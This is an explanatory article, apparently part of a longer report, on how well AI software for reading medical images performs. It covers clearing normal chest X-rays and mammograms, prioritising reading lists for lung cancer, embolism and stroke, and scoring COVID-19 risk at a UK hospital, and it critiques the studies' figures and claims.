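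The number of misses doesn't show how serious they are. When the Danish researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the hospital reports (87.2%), it missed critical findings on 27 scans, while the reports missed them on 14. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner explains that radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret an image and the software does not. Rule-out software therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to do no more harm. In this study, the software's rate of critical misses was no higher than the reports' once its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

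Two of the scans show how the software's errors differ from the radiologist's. One patient had a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist sent her for a CT scan, but the software cleared her at the 98% setting and flagged her only at the stricter ones. In the other patient, a 30-year-old woman, the radiologist missed enlarged lymph nodes that the software flagged at every setting.

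Plesner limits the claim to normal scans and wants a prospective trial before hospitals adopt the method widely. In RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, he says AI should not make diagnoses autonomously.

### A product used outside its purpose

The threshold matters even more when a hospital borrows software that its manufacturer built for something else. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, tried this with a Lunit product that gives each X-ray a score for ten abnormalities. They treated a scan as normal if the highest of the ten scores was low enough. On 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, they compared a cautious threshold with the manufacturer's default, which is meant for finding disease:

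| | Cautious threshold | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scans classified as normal | 314 | 753 |
| Share of chest X-ray workload removed | 15% | 36% |
| Relevant but non-urgent findings missed | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent findings missed | 4 | 28 |
| Critical findings missed | 0 | 0 |

The default setting more than doubles the saving but misses seven times as many urgent findings. Three of the 4 misses at the cautious setting look less alarming on inspection. One was a nodule that earlier CT scans had already shown to be stable, and two were minor changes that not all three expert readers considered urgent. The fourth was a real mass at the root of the lung. Schalekamp and colleagues point out that the true time saving would be below 15%, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read.

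*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of 11 studies, gives figures from 15% to 99.8% for the share of scans that software can clear. Part of the spread comes from mixing two measures. For both Plesner and Schalekamp, the review lists the share of normal scans cleared (28% and 53%), which is much larger than the share of all scans cleared. The 99.8% comes from an Indian study in which the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

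The largest real-world test in the review took place in Moscow, where software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, about one for every 1,100 cleared. The review also reports no false positives among some 315,000 normal scans, which is hard to believe of any software and may mean that every flagged scan was counted as abnormal. The reviewers, whose lead author also led the Moscow study, call the technology ready for clinical practice but rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

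### Replacing one of two mammogram readers

In breast screening, the milder form of rule-out drops only one of the two readers, as MASAI did for most women. ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study that tried AI as a third reader, also tested this substitution. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and Lunit's software each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women at the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Since every woman had all three assessments, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination would have found:

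| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Ciurescu and colleagues report a ratio to double reading of 1.04 for one radiologist with AI (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09) and 0.98 for AI alone (0.93 to 1.04). Both met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

"AI alone" is full rule-out, so no radiologist reads the mammograms that the software passes, although people still discuss the ones it flags. This approach would have missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist flagged, while double reading would have missed 19 cancers, in different women, that only the software flagged.

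Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in breast screening. The published conclusion was more careful and called for controlled implementation with risk management and follow-up of real-world performance, according to MedTech Dive. MedTech Dive also reports that Lunit helped fund the research.

The caution is sensible, because two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms in ScreenTrustCAD. A radiologist who knows that the only other reader is a program might search harder or might relax. The comparison also leaves out any cancer that all three readers missed.

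A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, raises the question of whether AI and radiologists find different kinds of cancer. One radiologist with AI would have found 96.5% of 115 cancers, while two radiologists found 91.3%, a difference that could be chance. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a slower-growing type. Of the 13 cancers the software missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the receptors many breast cancer drugs act on. The study had just 12 triple-negative cancers, too few to show that the software is worse than radiologists at finding them. Still, a programme that missed a few more aggressive tumours but found a larger number of slow-growing ones could improve its detection rate without helping patients much.

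The result also depends on which radiologist the software replaces. In the Danish programme simulated in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, second readers had more experience and performed better than first readers, so the researchers expected detection to drop when the software replaced them. Replacing one of the two readers can also save less than half the labour. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation on 275,900 mammograms, put the saving at 30% to 45%. The software and the radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists do, and the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

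Removing both readers from the lowest-risk mammograms would save more. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* estimates what this would have cost among 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening:

| Mammograms classified as normal | Screen-detected cancers among them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) |
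| 90% | 423 (7.1%) |

As the share of mammograms that nobody reads rises from 50% to 70%, the programme misses one more cancer for about every 2,400 additional women whose mammograms go unread. From 70% to 90%, it misses one more for every 640.

### Where software may report alone

Europe has gone furthest in letting AI settle cases alone. In September 2026, Vara obtained CE certification for software that reports normal breast screens with no direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers 32 European countries, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Medical devices need CE certification to be sold in the European Union, and this one lets Vara sell its software for that purpose. It doesn't require national screening programmes to stop using human readers.

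Approval also applies to a particular product and use. When Schalekamp and colleagues wrote, Lunit's chest software had a CE mark for detecting abnormalities but no approval for reporting normal scans on its own. The 2024 Danish study also used its software off-label.

In the United States, rule-out software still has no device class of its own. The FDA has taken a smaller step towards automated reporting. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the agency had granted a breakthrough designation to First Read, its software for drafting chest X-ray reports. The designation is meant to speed a product's path to market but is not a clearance. The company says clinicians keep final approval.

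Some hospital managers want to go further. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospital system, said in spring 2026 that the system could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if it took on the regulatory challenge. He proposed letting AI read mammograms first and calling in a radiologist only for abnormal results, as Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reports. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading would immediately cause patient harm and death. ScreenTrustCAD suggests that Suhail's prediction is too strong for mammograms, at least when the product is well tested and people review what it flags. It doesn't support extending Katz's proposal to the rest of radiology.

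### Misses that nobody is placed to notice

A radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for pneumonia may notice a tumour in a rib. Software clears a scan based only on the findings it can recognise. Lunit's product probably missed the mass in the Dutch study because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. Under triage, a patient whose finding the software can't recognise waits longer, like the patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage in the queueing model, but under rule-out the patient gets a normal report. Software that recognises more findings reduces the problem, and the program in the 2024 Danish study drew on 85, but some rare diseases will fall outside any list.

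Performance can also drift after installation, such as when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating a different group of patients. Carriero, Groenhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, warn that a model trained at one institution may do badly on images from elsewhere, and that hospitals may need to monitor and retrain it continually.

With diagnostic AI, radiologists have a chance of spotting the decline because they see scans on which the software is wrong, whereas with rule-out the only errors they see are false alarms. In the hypothetical group in which 10% of scans are abnormal, a fall in sensitivity from 99% to 95% would raise the number of misses from 1 to 5 per 1,000 scans. The number of cleared scans would rise only from 425 to 429, a change that a manager watching the daily totals would not notice.

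Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist at the company Rad AI, concludes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* that taking the radiologist out moves the risk to patients and makes it less clear who is responsible for an error.

Supporters of rule-out can answer that human readers also miss findings without anyone noticing. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, researchers ran software over 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported, and an outside radiologist checked the 5,289 cases where the software and the report disagreed. The radiologist identified 47 relevant findings missing from the reports, about 1 for every 500 X-rays. The true number is probably higher, because nobody checked the scans where the software and the report agreed. A rule-out program that misses one finding in 1,000 cleared scans may therefore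 be no worse than current practice, but only a comparison on the same scans can show that.

### Auditing the cleared scans

The practical safeguard is an audit, in which radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the software cleared. An audit can estimate the miss rate and reveal drift, but it does little for the patients already missed. If a hospital audits 5% of the 806 cleared scans in the example, it reads 40 of them and has about a one in four chance of finding any of the 5 missed cases.

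The rarer misses are, the more scans auditors must check. If they find no disease in n scans, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 cleared scan in 1,000 is abnormal, they need about 3,000 scans with no misses. A large hospital could check that many chest X-rays, but the method is almost unworkable for mammograms. At the 50% setting in the million-mammogram study, the software cleared about one screen-detected cancer per 24,000 mammograms, so auditors would have to read 24,000 to expect to find one. A screening programme would have to rely mainly on counting interval cancers, which can take a year or more to appear.

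Software can make the search more efficient. In the study of 25,104 X-rays, the outside radiologist reviewed all 5,289 disagreements in under five hours, at about 3 seconds each. A hospital could run a second, independent program over every cleared scan and have a radiologist look only at the disagreements. The Moscow group proposes a stricter version, in which two programs analyse each X-ray and any disagreement is resolved in favour of the patient's safety. The group estimates that this would reduce the cost saving only from 43.7% to 40.4%, and expects it to eliminate clinically significant errors. That is too optimistic, because two programs are likely to miss some of the same faint findings. Hospitals would still need humans to check a random sample to find out how many findings both programs miss.

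The first Danish study suggests a slower start, with radiologists still reviewing the X-rays that the software reports by itself. This saves no labour at first, but it gives a hospital its own count of misses before any patient depends on the software alone. If the count is low enough, the hospital could then review only a sample.

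## Whether earlier reading reaches the patient

Unlike rule-out software, which can save a hospital labour, triage software can only save time. It saves that time at the start of a process in which a flag leads to an earlier report, then to another test or an appointment, and then to treatment. Most studies of triage software follow patients only as far as the report. The few that followed them further found very different results for lung cancer and stroke.

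### Chest X-rays from general practice

In England, the first test for lung cancer is often a chest X-ray requested by a GP. If it looks suspicious, the national pathway requires a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI to prioritize these X-rays leads to earlier diagnosis.

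The LungIMPACT trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts (hospital groups) between July 2023 and December 2024. Qure.ai's qXR software analysed every X-ray, and the radiologist or reporting radiographer (a radiographer trained to interpret X-rays as well as take them) who wrote the report could always see its marks. The researchers randomised only the reading order, by day. On about half of the days, the software also sent an alert to the reading list for every X-ray it rated as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately.

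Because both groups had the marks, the trial isolates the effect of reading order but can't show whether a hospital is better off with qXR than without it.

| Median time from the X-ray | Usual order | AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
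| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

The time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because the researchers counted every later CT scan, including many unrelated to the X-ray. They therefore also looked at scans within 14 days, where the median was 8 days in both groups. That comparison leaves out everyone who waited longer, so it can't show whether prioritisation got more patients scanned within 14 days. The counts suggest that it may have. With prioritisation, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) without it. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce between groups of this size, but it is weak evidence because the researchers did not plan this comparison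 and they randomised days rather than patients. The number of scans within the 72-hour limit was almost identical, at 241 and 236.

Woznitza and colleagues write that the trial shows "conclusively" that prioritisation had no impact on the time to CT or diagnosis. That is a little too strong for diagnosis, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. They designed the trial to detect a 10-day improvement, and the result makes a gain of that size unlikely, but the trial could not have detected a gain of half a day.

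### Thirteen hours in a six-week wait

If a report arrived 13 hours sooner and all of that time carried through to diagnosis, the median patient would be diagnosed after about 45.5 days instead of 46. Some of the saved hours are probably lost, since a booking office that opens in the morning treats a report from 6 p.m. the same as one from 7 a.m. the next day. The median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days in April 2025.

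Even the 13 hours may overstate the software's benefit. With a backlog of a day or two, flagged X-rays from an alert day are read before X-rays from other days, so part of the gap may be extra delay in the comparison group. Among the X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed about something, the software marked 19,215 for an opacity (a dense or hazy patch), which is a fifth of all the X-rays in the trial. When flags are that frequent, flagged X-rays also wait in a long queue.

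An earlier trial with the same lead researcher, radioX, had much better results without any AI. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which randomised half-day sessions at Homerton University Hospital in London and included 8,682 X-rays. In some sessions, a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left the department, and anyone with a suspicious result was offered a same-day CT scan. In the others, radiographers reported within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 with standard reporting.

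Faster reporting can hardly explain the month's difference in time to diagnosis, because the standard reports took a median of only one hour. In LungIMPACT, a 13-hour difference in reporting went with a difference of two days at most. The immediate sessions differed in that the patient was still in the building and a scanner was ready to take them. Fifteen of radioX's 49 cancer patients had a CT on the day of their X-ray. LungIMPACT had only 172 same-day CT scans in total, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without.

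The halving in radioX probably exaggerates the benefit. With only 27 cancers in one group and 22 in the other, a few patients can change the median a lot. The fastest quarter of patients had their diagnosis within 19 days in one group and 29 in the other, and three-quarters had it within 70 and 78 days. Those gaps are 10 and 8 days, compared with 31 days between the medians. The true gain may be closer to a week or two, which would still be far more than LungIMPACT's prioritisation achieved.

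LungIMPACT left each hospital's procedures unchanged because requiring immediate review of every flagged X-ray would have tested a new pathway rather than the AI's ordering. That was a reasonable choice, but it meant the trial tested prioritisation where staff often had no way to act on it.

Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed staff at the five sites. One department had 13 reporting radiographers and already offered same-day CT, so staff there expected little from the software. At another, which had no spare CT capacity, a radiologist compared same-day scanning to squeezing a balloon: "if we're doing those now, what are we not doing?" Moving one image up the reading list also means that others are read later. Likewise, unless the scanner has free slots, moving one patient's CT forward delays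 another's, and radioX did not measure the wait for those other patients.

Woznitza and colleagues review two smaller evaluations in which care became faster after hospitals introduced AI for chest X-rays. Both services also made other changes, so neither evaluation can show how much the software contributed. In the Scottish evaluation, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway. In the other, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after an extensive redesign.

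### Cancers the software marked and the report did not

LungIMPACT also compared the software result with the human report for every X-ray. The two disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. They did not review the other 1,756, which involved common and less serious findings, because the study capped the number of reviews in those categories.

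In the abstract, Woznitza and colleagues write that expert review identified actionable findings in 6,750 cases (23.9%). The detailed results give a lower number:

| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Suspected lung cancer | 672 |
| Lung nodule that needs a CT | 559 |
| Suspected other cancer | 52 |
| Other chest finding for a respiratory specialist | 488 |
| Finding outside the chest for a hospital specialist | 146 |
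| Incidental finding for the GP | 3,077 |
| Total with a recommended action | 4,994 |
| No actionable finding | 21,511 |

The two totals add up to the 26,505 reviewed X-rays, so the share with an actionable finding is 18.8%. The abstract's count is 1,756 higher. It appears to come from subtracting the 21,511 from all 28,261 disagreements, which counts the unreviewed X-rays as actionable.

Not all of the 4,994 cases are human misses, either. An X-ray entered the review if the software and the report differed on any finding, so a report could describe a tumour correctly and differ only about the size of the heart. The software was also wrong more often than right about the abnormalities it marked on these X-rays, with 28,133 false findings and 13,975 true ones. The people who wrote the reports told the researchers that they could dismiss most of the false findings quickly.

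A further analysis covers the 558 patients with lung cancer:

| Human report | Software | Patients | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The 53 patients in the third row waited about 68 days longer than those whose X-rays both had called abnormal. No change in reading order could save that much, so for lung cancer the larger opportunity seems to lie in what the reader finds, as supporters of diagnostic AI would expect. (The second row matters for rule-out. If the software had cleared X-rays by itself, those 22 patients would have had normal reports.)

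But 53 is an upper limit on the cancers that better use of the software could have caught earlier. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they counted the software's result as abnormal if it marked anything, even an enlarged heart. They know of only a few cases in which the reporter definitely made an error. Reporters in both groups could also see the marks, so a mark alone was evidently not enough, and someone who has dismissed many false marks may well dismiss a true one.

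### Pulmonary embolism in Chicago

Pulmonary embolism involves a shorter chain, because doctors can often start drug treatment once they have the report. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, measured how much sooner that report came at an academic hospital in Chicago. They compared 4,694 CT scans for suspected embolism from before the hospital started using Aidoc's triage software with 6,558 from afterwards. They also put the department's own arrival and reading times into the FDA researchers' queueing model to see what saving it would predict. The table shows mean turnaround times, in minutes, for scans that did show an embolism:

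| | Before | After | Saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The saving outside working hours could easily be due to chance. A new scan of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so a flagged scan had more scans to move ahead of in the queue during working hours.

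The match with the model is encouraging, but the confidence interval for the working-hours saving is wide (6 to 39 minutes), so quite different predictions would also have matched. Thompson and colleagues also had to exclude 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the records showed the report as finished before the scan. This happened because staff entered the scan's end time by hand, sometimes late. The fastest reports were the most likely to be excluded, so the true turnaround times were probably shorter than those in the table.

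A bigger concern is that the period with the software began around December 2019, so it almost coincides with the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how many patients had scans and why. The small change outside working hours is somewhat reassuring, since the pandemic affected nights and weekends too.

The other embolism studies that Thompson and colleagues summarise report mixed results. On scans that doctors ordered because they suspected an embolism, three groups measured savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes. Only the 12-minute saving was significant, but the three results are close enough that they may reflect much the same effect. Topff and colleagues found a much larger saving for embolisms that nobody suspected, on scans taken for other reasons. Median turnaround for these fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148. At another hospital, the change for unsuspected embolisms was not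 significant, so a long wait does not guarantee a saving.

### Scans that staff already read quickly

Studies of brain haemorrhage show a similar divide between urgent and routine scans. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compares how long flagged and unflagged head scans waited before a radiologist opened them, with median waits in minutes:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
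|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 14 | 16 |
| Inpatients | 298 | 298 |
| Outpatients | 35 | 326 |

Emergency scans got attention within about 15 minutes, whether or not the software flagged them. For outpatients the difference in waiting time was almost five hours, though only 39 of them had a flagged scan. The inpatient difference, also reported as significant, appears in the average wait (352 and 390 minutes) but not in the median. These figures compare different patients over the same period, so they don't show how long the flagged patients would have waited without the software.

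Before-and-after studies in emergency settings also found small time savings. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites one in which the mean time to a report fell from 75 to 69 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* describes another, by Davis and colleagues, in which it fell from 67 to 59 minutes and the stay in the emergency department fell from 471 to 425 minutes. Getting reports 8 minutes sooner cannot easily explain a 46-minute drop in length of stay, so other changes at the hospital probably contributed.

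The same doubt applies to a larger claim about time in hospital. *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE* (Petry, Lansky and colleagues, 2022) compared patients with brain haemorrhage or pulmonary embolism at one hospital before and after it adopted triage software. For haemorrhage, the average stay fell from 10.92 to 9.62 days, according to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. Reading a scan earlier might occasionally prevent a deterioration that would have added weeks to a patient's stay, but it would have to do so for many patients to shorten the average by 1.3 days.

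The largest time savings came from routine scans. In the study where hidden reordering cut the wait for a report from hours to minutes, the software upgraded 60 scans in three months. *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* points out that the researchers did not record what happened to those patients.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mean turnaround time for 1,054 chest X-rays in Singapore fell from 876 minutes to 82. This is weak evidence about the effect of sorting, because the radiologists also had an AI tool that helped write the reports. Sorting alone could not have caused the 89% fall in the time for normal X-rays, because it moves them back in the queue. The study also measured turnaround from the start of the radiologist's reading session, not from when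 the X-ray was taken.

### Stroke alerts and the start of treatment

For stroke, researchers have traced the effect of AI alerts as far as treatment in a randomised trial. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied four stroke centres in the Houston area that switched on Viz.ai's alerts one after another. The order was random, except that the academic centre went last. This design matters because stroke centres constantly work to treat patients faster, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, improvements that were coming anyway can look like effects of the software.

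The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, in which a specialist passes a catheter up to the brain to remove the clot. With the software, the procedure started 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival at the hospital (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a baseline of about 100 minutes. Most of the time saved was between the CT scan and the procedure, where an alert would be expected to help.

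Before-and-after studies have found similar results. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes one with 262 patients, in which treatment at the main stroke centre began 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less.

Besides sending alerts, Viz.ai's app let the whole team at the Houston hospitals view the images on their phones and message one another, so neurologists, anaesthetists and nurses could prepare at the same time instead of in turn. The researchers add that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see how each case was progressing. The trial is therefore evidence for the alerts, images and messaging combined, and a group-messaging app without AI might have produced part of the benefit.

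It is uncertain whether patients recovered better. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the software in place could live independently, compared with 32% before, but the difference could be due to chance. By the estimate used earlier for stroke, treating patients 11 minutes sooner would leave about 3 in 100 with less disability. A trial would need roughly 4,000 patients in each group to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in the share who live independently.

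Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a statistically significant drop that is far larger than saving 11 minutes could plausibly explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation. They note that patients in the later group had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds, though neither difference was significant. The later group's first CT scans also showed slightly less brain damage.

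The trial covered only patients who had the procedure, so it can't show how many false alerts the teams handled or whether anyone went untreated because the software raised no alert.

Alerts can also change how many patients get treatment. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a hospital network where the software notified a specialist embolism team directly. Transfers to that team rose from 36 in the year before this began to 75 in the second year after, and catheter procedures to remove clots rose from 10 to 28. Those figures show that doctors acted on the alerts, but not that the 18 additional procedures helped patients.

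### When the order of reading matters

Triage software saves the most time in a busy department, but that time matters only if the disease can do harm within it. Patients with an urgent disease seldom wait long, because a doctor who suspects a stroke or an embolism marks the scan as urgent and someone reads it soon. That leaves a fairly small group who could benefit from the software, those with an urgent condition that nobody suspected, on a routine scan that would otherwise wait for hours or days. The best case for it is probably an embolism on a cancer patient's follow-up scan, because earlier reading could save days and treatment does not depend on a free CT slot.

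In an emergency department that opens every head scan within 15 minutes, triage software can save little time, and a gain of two minutes is a poor reason to accept even a small risk of automation bias.

Someone also has to be free to act on the report. The Houston teams could start preparing as soon as the alert arrived, whereas a patient in LungIMPACT joined a queue for CT. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to prioritise GP-requested chest X-rays, and call the cost considerable and avoidable. That is sound advice where patients wait two weeks for a CT. A hospital with spare CT slots might still benefit from another of their suggestions, in which a flag prompts an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, the next tests follow at once. The patient would need to still be in the building, as in radioX. The hospital could get much of the same benefit without AI if it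 had enough radiographers to report every X-ray on the spot.

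## Sorting patients: COVID-19 screening and emergency departments

LungIMPACT changed the order in which staff reported X-rays, mostly after the patients had gone home. Emergency departments have to sort patients rather than X-rays, and a patient's category can decide where they wait, whether staff isolate them, and which tests and treatment they get before a specialist reviews their case.

This makes errors more harmful. A radiologist can still read a delayed scan, but when a hospital puts an infected patient into a shared bay, a positive test the next day can't undo the other patients' exposure. False alarms now put the flagged patients themselves at risk, because they may spend the night among infectious people. *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* (Soltan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 11.3% of hospital patients with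 COVID-19 in the UK's first wave caught it after admission, with triage failures and slow tests among the causes.

### Chest X-rays at the Royal Bolton Hospital

The Royal Bolton Hospital in Greater Manchester had 20 radiologists for more than 45,000 chest X-rays a year, according to Health Innovation Manchester's *Royal Bolton Hospital joins forces with Qure.ai to use AI*. Patients often waited six hours or more for a specialist to look at their X-ray. In September 2019, the hospital's lead radiologist, Rizwan Malik, designed a cautious trial of Qure.ai's qXR, the software that LungIMPACT later used. For six months, qXR would give a second opinion on X-rays that trainees had read. It would take over the checking only if it consistently matched Malik's opinion. The hospital's committees took four months to approve the trial, as AIS Channel's *Doctors are using AI to triage covid-19 patients*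 (2020) recounts.

After COVID-19 arrived, swab results took more than 24 hours and many doctors were isolating at home. In April 2020 the hospital began running an adapted version of qXR on every chest X-ray.

Qure.ai adapted its existing X-ray software to screen for COVID-19 instead of training a new program. *Re-purposing qXR for COVID-19* explains that the software already recognised many X-ray findings, and that an added step combined them into a COVID-19 risk score. Hazy or solid patches near the outer edges of both lungs raised the score, while a cavity, a nodule or fluid around the lung lowered it. The software also measured how much of the lung was affected, so doctors could compare one day's X-ray with the next.

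The main users of the score were the doctors treating the patients. According to the manufacturer's *The impact of AI at The Royal Bolton NHS Hospital, UK* (2022), they used it to sort patients into high, medium and low priority, including out of hours and when the doctor had little experience with chest X-rays. The BBC's *The groundbreaking way to search lungs for signs of Covid-19* quotes Malik as saying that it helped them decide "which patients they'll admit, which they'll send home". It also reports that he had previously done consultancy work for Qure.ai, but said the software had gone through the standard checks and procurement.

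The software was diagnostic AI, although people called its use triage, because it gave a doctor possible findings from the X-ray. The doctor then used those findings to sort the patient. As with the stroke alerts behind the FDA's 2022 warning, the result could reach a non-radiologist before any radiologist had read the image.

After the score was given, radiologists still reported the X-rays, and the swab result came back a day or so later. Doctors could also override the score, as Malik stressed in *Royal Bolton NHS FT deployment of AI to support chest imaging*, an article on the health technology news site HTN. These checks gave individual patients some protection, but neither HTN nor the manufacturer reports how often the score was wrong or how often it changed where a patient went.

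qXR had European certification for tuberculosis. When Qure.ai asked the UK's device regulator for an exemption to cover COVID-19, the regulator refused and, in Malik's words, "told us to shut down". The team challenged the decision and won.

Other doctors asked for stronger evidence at the time. Thomas Daniels, a respiratory specialist in Southampton, told the BBC that such tools needed randomised trials to show whether patients fared better. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, worried that an inexperienced doctor might change a patient's treatment because the software had misread the image. He did not object to hospitals trying new tools quickly, but he thought the evidence "wouldn't be too hard to get" and noted that nobody had presented any.

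### How accurate was the score?

The manufacturer reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 77%. If 1,000 patients arrive and 10% are infected, the software misses 9 of the 100 infected patients and wrongly flags 207 of the other 900. If 40% are infected, it misses 36 and wrongly flags 138. About one in 78 unflagged patients is infected in the first case and about one in 14 in the second, so a "low risk" result is much less reliable at the height of an outbreak.

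The manufacturer's figures are probably too favourable. They come from a test on 11,479 X-rays, of which 515 belonged to patients with a positive swab. The other 10,964 dated from before the pandemic, and 9,000 of those were normal. In an emergency department, patients without COVID-19 have come in because something else is wrong, often with their lungs, and COVID-19 is much harder to tell from heart failure or another pneumonia than from a healthy chest. Even on normal X-rays, the software must have raised at least 500 false alarms, because its specificity of 77.5% means about 2,470 in total and only 1,964 of the uninfected X-rays showed any abnormality.

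Other readers scored lower in tests on patients with suspected COVID-19. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, Baruah, Runge and colleagues (2022) tested BlueDocAI, a different commercial product, on 120 patients with symptoms, half of them infected. Its sensitivity and specificity were both about 65%, and three radiologists did no better, at 61% and 60%. *Diagnostic accuracy of initial chest radiograph compared to SARS-CoV-2 PCR* reported a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 76% for ordinary hospital reports, among patients of whom 40% tested positive.

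| Per 1,000 patients | Missed, 10% infected | False alarms, 10% infected | Missed, 40% infected | False alarms, 40% infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR, manufacturer's figures | 9 | 207 | 36 | 138 |
| BlueDocAI | 35 | 315 | 140 | 210 |
| Hospital reports | 39 | 216 | 156 | 144 |

None of this proves that qXR did as badly as BlueDocAI. But an infected person's lungs may look normal, which limits what any reader can detect from these images. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs*, a chest radiologist found nothing wrong on 65% of the readable X-rays from infected people. Another program, CAD4COVID-XRay, reached an area under the curve of only 0.60 on 3,231 people in that study, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

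X-rays are more informative in sicker patients. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting* reports that an expert radiologist recognised 79% of infections at a European hospital where 80% of suspected patients tested positive in early 2020. Two trainees reading together recognised 75%, but their specificity was 58%, compared with the expert's 81%. That gap supports Bolton's approach, since junior doctors working at night might well have gained from a second opinion. But because infection was so common, more than half of the patients whose X-rays the expert judged negative had COVID-19.

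### What an error meant on a ward

A missed patient could end up in a bay with uninfected people, and a false alarm could put an uninfected patient among the infected. A rough calculation shows how much these errors matter. Suppose a hospital fills four-bed bays at random, either from all 1,000 patients or separately from the flagged and unflagged ones. If a share h of a group is uninfected, the chance that a patient's three neighbours are all uninfected is about h³. With the manufacturer's figures and 10% infected, 207 of the 298 flagged patients are uninfected, so a patient flagged by mistake has this chance of sharing a bay with an infected person:

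1 − (207/298)³ = 0.66

For an uninfected patient whom the software left unflagged, the chance is about 4%. Without any sorting, it would be 27% for everyone. The totals are:

| Uninfected patients sharing a bay with an infected one | 10% infected (of 900) | 40% infected (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 244 | 470 |
| Sorting with the manufacturer's figures for qXR | 164 | 228 |
| Sorting with BlueDocAI's measured accuracy | 229 | 426 |

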